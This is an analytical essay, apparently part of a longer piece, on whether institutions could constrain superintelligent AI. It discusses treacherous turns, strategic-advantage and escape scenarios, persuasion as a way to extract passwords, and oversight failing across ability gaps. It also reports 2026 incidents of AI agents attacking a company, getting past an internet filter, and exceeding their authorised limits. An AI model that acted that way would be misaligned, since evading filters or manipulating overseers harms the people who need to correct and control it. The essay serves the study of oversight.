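One of their examples is a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when competing AI assistants make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. To put numbers on it, suppose past records show that an honest assistant finds a table on 80% of Fridays, while one that books several restaurants and cancels late would find one on 95%. Thousands of people switch to the second kind. Restaurants start overbooking to protect themselves, so some turn away diners with confirmed bookings while tables elsewhere stay empty. The second kind of assistant now finds a table on only 70% of Fridays, which is 25 percentage points below the prediction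 and 10 points below what users got when everyone's assistant was honest.

Trivedi and colleagues call a policy *self-undermining* when improving its score in the old world lowers its score in the new one. They prove that this happens under certain conditions, chiefly that others respond strongly and that their responses hurt the AI's results. A small improvement then brings the same direct gain as if nobody reacted, but other people's reactions also cause a loss, which exceeds the gain if the reactions are strong enough.

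They describe three channels through which the world adapts:

- *Behavioural*: people change their habits and skills. Regular users of satellite navigation, for example, form weaker mental maps.
- *Institutional*: organisations change their rules, as universities did when students began to write with AI.
- *Algorithmic*: other programs learn to respond. Pricing programs that compete with each other can settle on high prices even though nobody told them to collude.

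When the software company that He and colleagues studied introduced an AI coding tool, people reviewed 89% of its pull requests. Later, almost a third received no human review. A test of the tool at the time it was introduced would provide little information about the effects of a mistake after review had declined.

People's responses can also make an AI more effective. The developers at that company got more out of their tools the longer they used them, so the tool may have performed better under P_π than under P. The proof about self-undermining policies assumes that the responses do harm, so it doesn't cover cases like this. The argument also doesn't support the slower prediction in particular, because restaurants can start overbooking within days while radiologists may take years to lose their skills. It is mainly a reason to distrust any forecast that infers a social effect directly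 from a test score, whether for next year or for 2060.

Trivedi and colleagues think that if developers kept training ever more capable systems as though the world didn't respond, they would get a *solipsistic* superintelligence. They expect that it could solve any task that doesn't change in response to it, but would be bad at cooperation, which they define as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. They doubt that greater capability would let it predict everyone's responses, because people also respond to predictions. They say this is why decades of better models haven't made financial markets reliably predictable. The comparison is useful but limited, since investors compete against others with similar tools, while a superintelligence might face much weaker opponents.

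Genewein and colleagues reply differently, although one of them, Joel Leibo, also co-wrote the paper they are replying to. They point out that the Legg-Hutter measure adds up performance over *all* computable tasks, including those in which other agents adapt and those that require cooperation, so an AI that maximised this score would not, in principle, be solipsistic. This is mathematically correct, because if the state s includes everything that others have seen the AI do, their reactions become part of a larger but fixed P.

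Since the score is incomputable, this argument defends the formula better than it defends any test people can use. Even the formula would give almost no weight to a realistic simulation of a city full of diners and restaurants, because the program would be so long. Genewein and colleagues concede in a footnote that building a cooperative superintelligence will probably require training and evaluation that go beyond today's mostly static tasks. The two papers therefore agree that a high score on a fixed set of questions, which is what most capability thresholds require, is weak evidence of how a system will do among people who are adapting to it.

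### How to tell the predictions apart

The most direct test would be to measure the delay between AI being able to do a kind of work and people using it for that work, and to compare the delays for kinds of work that are about equally difficult but have different rules. Suppose AI passes the same accuracy test for translating hotel brochures and court documents in January 2027. A hotel can use the translation immediately, while a court may insist that a certified translator sign it. If AI translates half of all brochures by 2028 and half of all court documents by 2029, the rules delayed its use in courts by about a year. If the court documents take until 2040, the date AI passed the accuracy test was almost useless for predicting when courts would use it.

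Existing adoption figures are too crude to show whether AI's capabilities predict its use. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives AI use in May 2026 as 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. Finance is far more regulated, so regulation clearly isn't the only factor. But banks also have more desk work that suits AI, and a bank counts as a user even if only its marketing department has a chatbot. Researchers would need to measure, for each task, both how well AI can do it and how much AI is used for it.

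They would also have to set the standard for "can do this" in advance, so that nobody could explain a long delay by saying the AI was never good enough.

Changes in the law would provide another test. If a country stopped requiring a signature on translated court documents and AI use jumped within months, that requirement had been the main obstacle. If use rose over several years instead, the courts probably also needed time to retrain their staff and learn when to trust the translations.

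Software may give an answer sooner, because researchers can measure how much of each improvement reaches the final product. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%. The increase in releases fell from more than a quarter of the increase in commits to less than a fifth, but the estimates for releases are imprecise, so this may not be a trend. If future agents can also review changes and decide what is ready to launch, the faster prediction implies that releases should start to catch up with commits. If releases fall further behind with each generation of tools, people's work in the later stages is still limiting how fast software is released.

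## Would institutions still constrain a superintelligent system?

A court can keep AI translations out of its files by requiring a certified translator's signature, but only if the AI can't get around the requirement. Some people think a superintelligence would always find a way. If laws, oversight and permissions no longer limit what a system does above some level of capability, a definition of ASI that ignores them loses little at that level. But if an AI's power always depends on the access people give it, such a definition leaves out much of what determines the AI's effects.

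### Power that nobody handed over

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently capable AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being shut down, so an AI might seek both even if its designers never mentioned them. Bostrom listed six skills that would help: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. The AI might not need all six at first, because one could lead to the others. For example, a system that could hack well might steal money and use it to hire people to build what it had designed.

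On this view, permissions matter only until the AI can get what it needs without them. Bostrom also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals cooperates while people can still stop it and changes its behaviour once they can't. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence that an AI was safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that people can know they would lose to a superintelligence without foreseeing its plan, just as an amateur can know they would lose to the chess program Stockfish without predicting its moves. They also think developers can't reliably give an AI the intended goals, and that humanity might not survive the first failure long enough to learn from it.

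The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A top program can give most players a knight and still win, but it would lose if it started with only its king and pawns. A new AI has no army, land or legal rights, while its opponents have all three. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that it could acquire the missing pieces by persuading, paying or deceiving people. The disagreement is therefore about how large a disadvantage intelligence can overcome, and we can't learn that from chess.

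### Governing something cleverer than its governors

Institutions might also fail without any hostile plan. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and the ruled have roughly similar minds. He imagines giving a superintelligence a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can override or dismiss it, they must periodically renew its authority, and it at least tries to do its job. He then uses six requirements to compare it with human institutions.

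| Requirement | Existing comparison | How a superintelligence is said to fail | What a solution would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can judge the reasons for decisions | Wisconsin judges may consult a secret risk score but must decide the sentence themselves | People may be unable to follow its reasoning even with full access to it | New political theory |
| Accountability: it shows its reasoning, answers for it and faces sanctions | Central banks publish minutes and testify to legislators, and politicians choose their leaders | Overseers can't evaluate its explanations or be sure that sanctions will work | Technical progress |
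| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators had a six-month limit | It would have to accept limits that it could overcome | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination: it has no uncontrolled power to interfere in people's lives | Courts, parliaments and member states check the European Commission | The gap in ability gives it that power, even if it never uses it | New political theory |
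| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower authorities can't | National parliaments can object to draft EU laws | It does nearly everything better, so its role keeps expanding | Better institutions |
| Resilience: government still works if it fails | Regulators added extra layers of financial supervision after 2008 | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost claims that safeguards that now fail separately would fail together under a superintelligence. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators who understand inflation. But overseers can judge a superintelligence's reasons, evaluate its performance and contest its decisions only if they can tell when it is wrong.

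Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of an AI's harmful decisions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 8 in every 1,000 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all miss the same ones because nobody can follow the AI's reasoning, 200 in every 1,000 get through, and a fourth reviewer with the same weakness wouldn't help.

The paper supports the strategic-advantage view less than it seems to. Most of its requirements concern whether a superintelligence *should* hold authority. For example, a perfectly kind one that nobody could overrule would still fail the non-domination test. The corrigibility requirement bears most directly on whether people could stop a superintelligence, but Rost leaves that question open. The AI might accept correction because of its values, because its design makes escape impossible, or because it concludes that keeping people's trust helps it govern. Nobody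 has shown that any of these would work.

Rost also calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain the usual safeguards, so those safeguards fail across a radical gap almost by definition. The paper doesn't establish how capable an AI must be to create such a gap, or whether every ASI would. Rost answers the related objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail democratic requirements by showing that these requirements give mixed results for existing institutions. He also accepts that several AIs checking each other might do better than the single system he considers.

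### Checking what nobody understands

Overseers can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found. A computer can verify the Riemann proof's 17 million lines of Lean even if no mathematician has read them all. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, proposes requiring AI that does important reasoning to put the claims a decision depends on into a form that independent programs can check. This would help overseers catch some of the mistakes made by a system more intelligent than they are.

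Park doesn't expect this to be enough. He thinks guardrails written by weaker minds won't permanently hold a mind that understands the guardrails better than their writers do, and a valid proof can still start from false premises. Formal checks can also miss gaps in a proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. When researchers had an automated system translate the disproof into Lean, the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the program's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation by assuming the two deepest results the disproof relied on. People who understood the subject still had to notice what was missing. Formal checking is also much less useful for a decision about a war or a budget, because people first have to agree on what would make the decision correct.

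### Why intelligence might not be power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger lies in AI gaining power, and that high capability need not lead to power. In the sequence people fear, capable AI first gains power, and humans then lose control of it. People who worry about superintelligence generally expect AI to gain power and try to make powerful AI share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI from gaining that power.

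They observe that modern people have brains much like those of their distant ancestors, but can change the planet's climate because of their knowledge and technology, which now include AI. They therefore compare a future AI with people who use AI, whereas the chess player in Yudkowsky and Soares's example has no chess program of his own.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from engineering and computer security, such as giving a system only the access its job requires, and circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit. They don't rely on a person approving every action, because they expect that approval would become a formality or that the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. Their analysis leaves out military AI, which is a large exception because a government's ability to enforce any other limit ultimately depends on force.

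Sienicki and Sienicki are less confident about control. An AI can have more influence than its formal authority suggests, since it might have access its operators never authorised or might sway the person who makes the decision. An organisation may also have the right to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running without it.

Access limits are only as strong as the people and software that enforce them. An AI that could persuade almost anyone might talk an employee into giving it a password, and one that could predict events far better than people might find ways around human defences. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others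 to act against their own interests. They think human performance is already close to the limit in both, partly because so much depends on chance.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that tested AI against much better persuaders than most earlier studies had used. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

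The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions and could earn bonuses for doing well against the AI, as well as prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
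| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI, saw which of their conversations had worked, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

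The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and writing speed. It had been sending about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

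This counts against the idea that people are already near the limit, at least in changing opinions by text. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, yet speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead here. But the result also supports their approach to control, since a simple cap on how much and how fast the AI could write removed its advantage without making the model less capable, though someone would have to enforce such a cap outside a laboratory.

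The experiments did not test the prediction about self-interest. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with £20 because people often give to charity willingly. Success in persuading people to donate up to £1 is weak evidence that an AI could persuade a guard to let it out of a secure system.

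Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The donation effects were no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters more for elections than for protecting a password, because a guard who changes his mind for only a few minutes can still give the password away.

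### AI wins a forecasting tournament

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still rated its professional forecasters above AI, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth. Entrants predicted, for example, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

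The cup's human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and its questions covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. It also reports the Forecasting Research Institute's July finding that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on another benchmark. Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't beat trained people by a meaningful margin. oliviahelens considers the predictions about persuasion and forecasting falsified or soon to be, which seems premature for both.

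Nobody knows how much further forecasting can improve. Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and perfect foresight scores 0. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the professionals on Metaculus 0.13 points better than that 50% baseline. That leaves roughly 0.12 points for a better forecaster to gain, but some of the remaining error must be due to chance, which no intelligence could remove.

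An AI planning to evade control would also need to make conditional forecasts, predicting how people would respond to each action it might take. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts think it still trails the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

Even a firm ceiling in forecasting wouldn't imply one elsewhere. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* accepts that forecasting may have a ceiling but predicts that AI will become wildly superhuman at most other things. Two of Bostrom's six skills, hacking and developing technology, depend much less on predicting elections, and OpenAI has already designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor's two examples are useful tests of their view, but ceilings in those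 two areas alone wouldn't establish their case for control.

### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues emphasise that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. No signal can travel faster than light, and incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction. For instance, forecasts of a particular day's weather are little better than chance beyond about 15 days ahead.

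Some of these limits are too distant to be reassuring. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that limit, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase about 3 × 10²⁹ bits per second. Similarly, some mathematical problems are impractical to solve exactly in the worst case, but an approximate answer may be good enough.

The time physical processes take is a more practical limit. Suppose scientists spend 30 days designing an experiment and 90 days growing the cells. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster could finish the design in about 43 minutes, but the project would still take just over 90 days. Inspectors could use that time to find a secret laboratory if they knew where to look. But the AI might find a way to avoid the experiment, or run thousands at once.

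Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits don't settle whether an ASI could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing. The limits also don't settle whether it could escape human control, because it would only have to be more capable than the people and machines trying to stop it.

### The pauses of 2026

Institutions restrained advanced AI in 2026, though mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's agents probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI traced it to its own agents on the 20th. In August OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until the 28th. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

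On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

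These decisions are evidence against the idea that commercial competition makes restraint impossible. A definition based only on capability would also miss that GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores did not determine whether the public could use it. But the companies stopped voluntarily, and the White House accord in September was voluntary too. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. In February, Semafor reported, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

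The pauses had not changed OpenAI's direction by 1 December, when Altman made his promise about how smart its next models would be. They also did not test whether a superintelligence could be controlled, because nobody had shown that the paused systems met the standard for one set by Bostrom or by Genewein and colleagues.

### Evidence that would favour one view

On both views, a company can usually switch off today's AI. If the sceptical view gives a 90% chance that a pause in 2026 will work and the optimistic view gives 95%, a successful pause would move someone undecided between them from 50% to only about 51% confidence in the optimistic view. More pauses of similar systems would add little. The possibility of a treacherous turn makes good behaviour even less informative, since a dangerous AI and a safe one might behave identically while both are weak.

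Failures are more informative, but people mostly know about the ones that were caught. The September agent got past a restriction during training and OpenAI detected it, but that doesn't show how many other attempts went unnoticed.

Researchers could learn more by planting known faults in an AI's work and asking less capable reviewers to find them. They would repeat the test with stronger AIs, giving the reviewers better tools each time. If the reviewers kept finding most of the faults as the capability gap widened, cognitive comparability would look less necessary than Rost thinks. If they missed more, and separate teams missed the same ones, his warning about safeguards failing together would be much more convincing. Applying the results to a superintelligence would still be an extrapolation, because it might hide faults in ways no weaker AI had tried.

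Another test would be to repeat Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of expert persuaders with an AI slowed to human speed, using later models. If the later models still only tie with the experts, simple limits on communication may keep working. If they win easily, those limits would need to become stricter as models improve. A harder version of the test would offer people a large payment for keeping a secret, so that revealing it would clearly be against their interests.

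Governments could also test whether they can stop an AI that its owner wants to keep running. A regulator might order a company to shut down a widely used system for a week while hospitals and banks switched to alternatives. A successful drill would show that the regulator had the authority to stop the system and that the alternatives worked. If the hospitals couldn't manage without the system, the regulator would already have lost much of its practical power to stop it, even if the AI was far from superintelligent.
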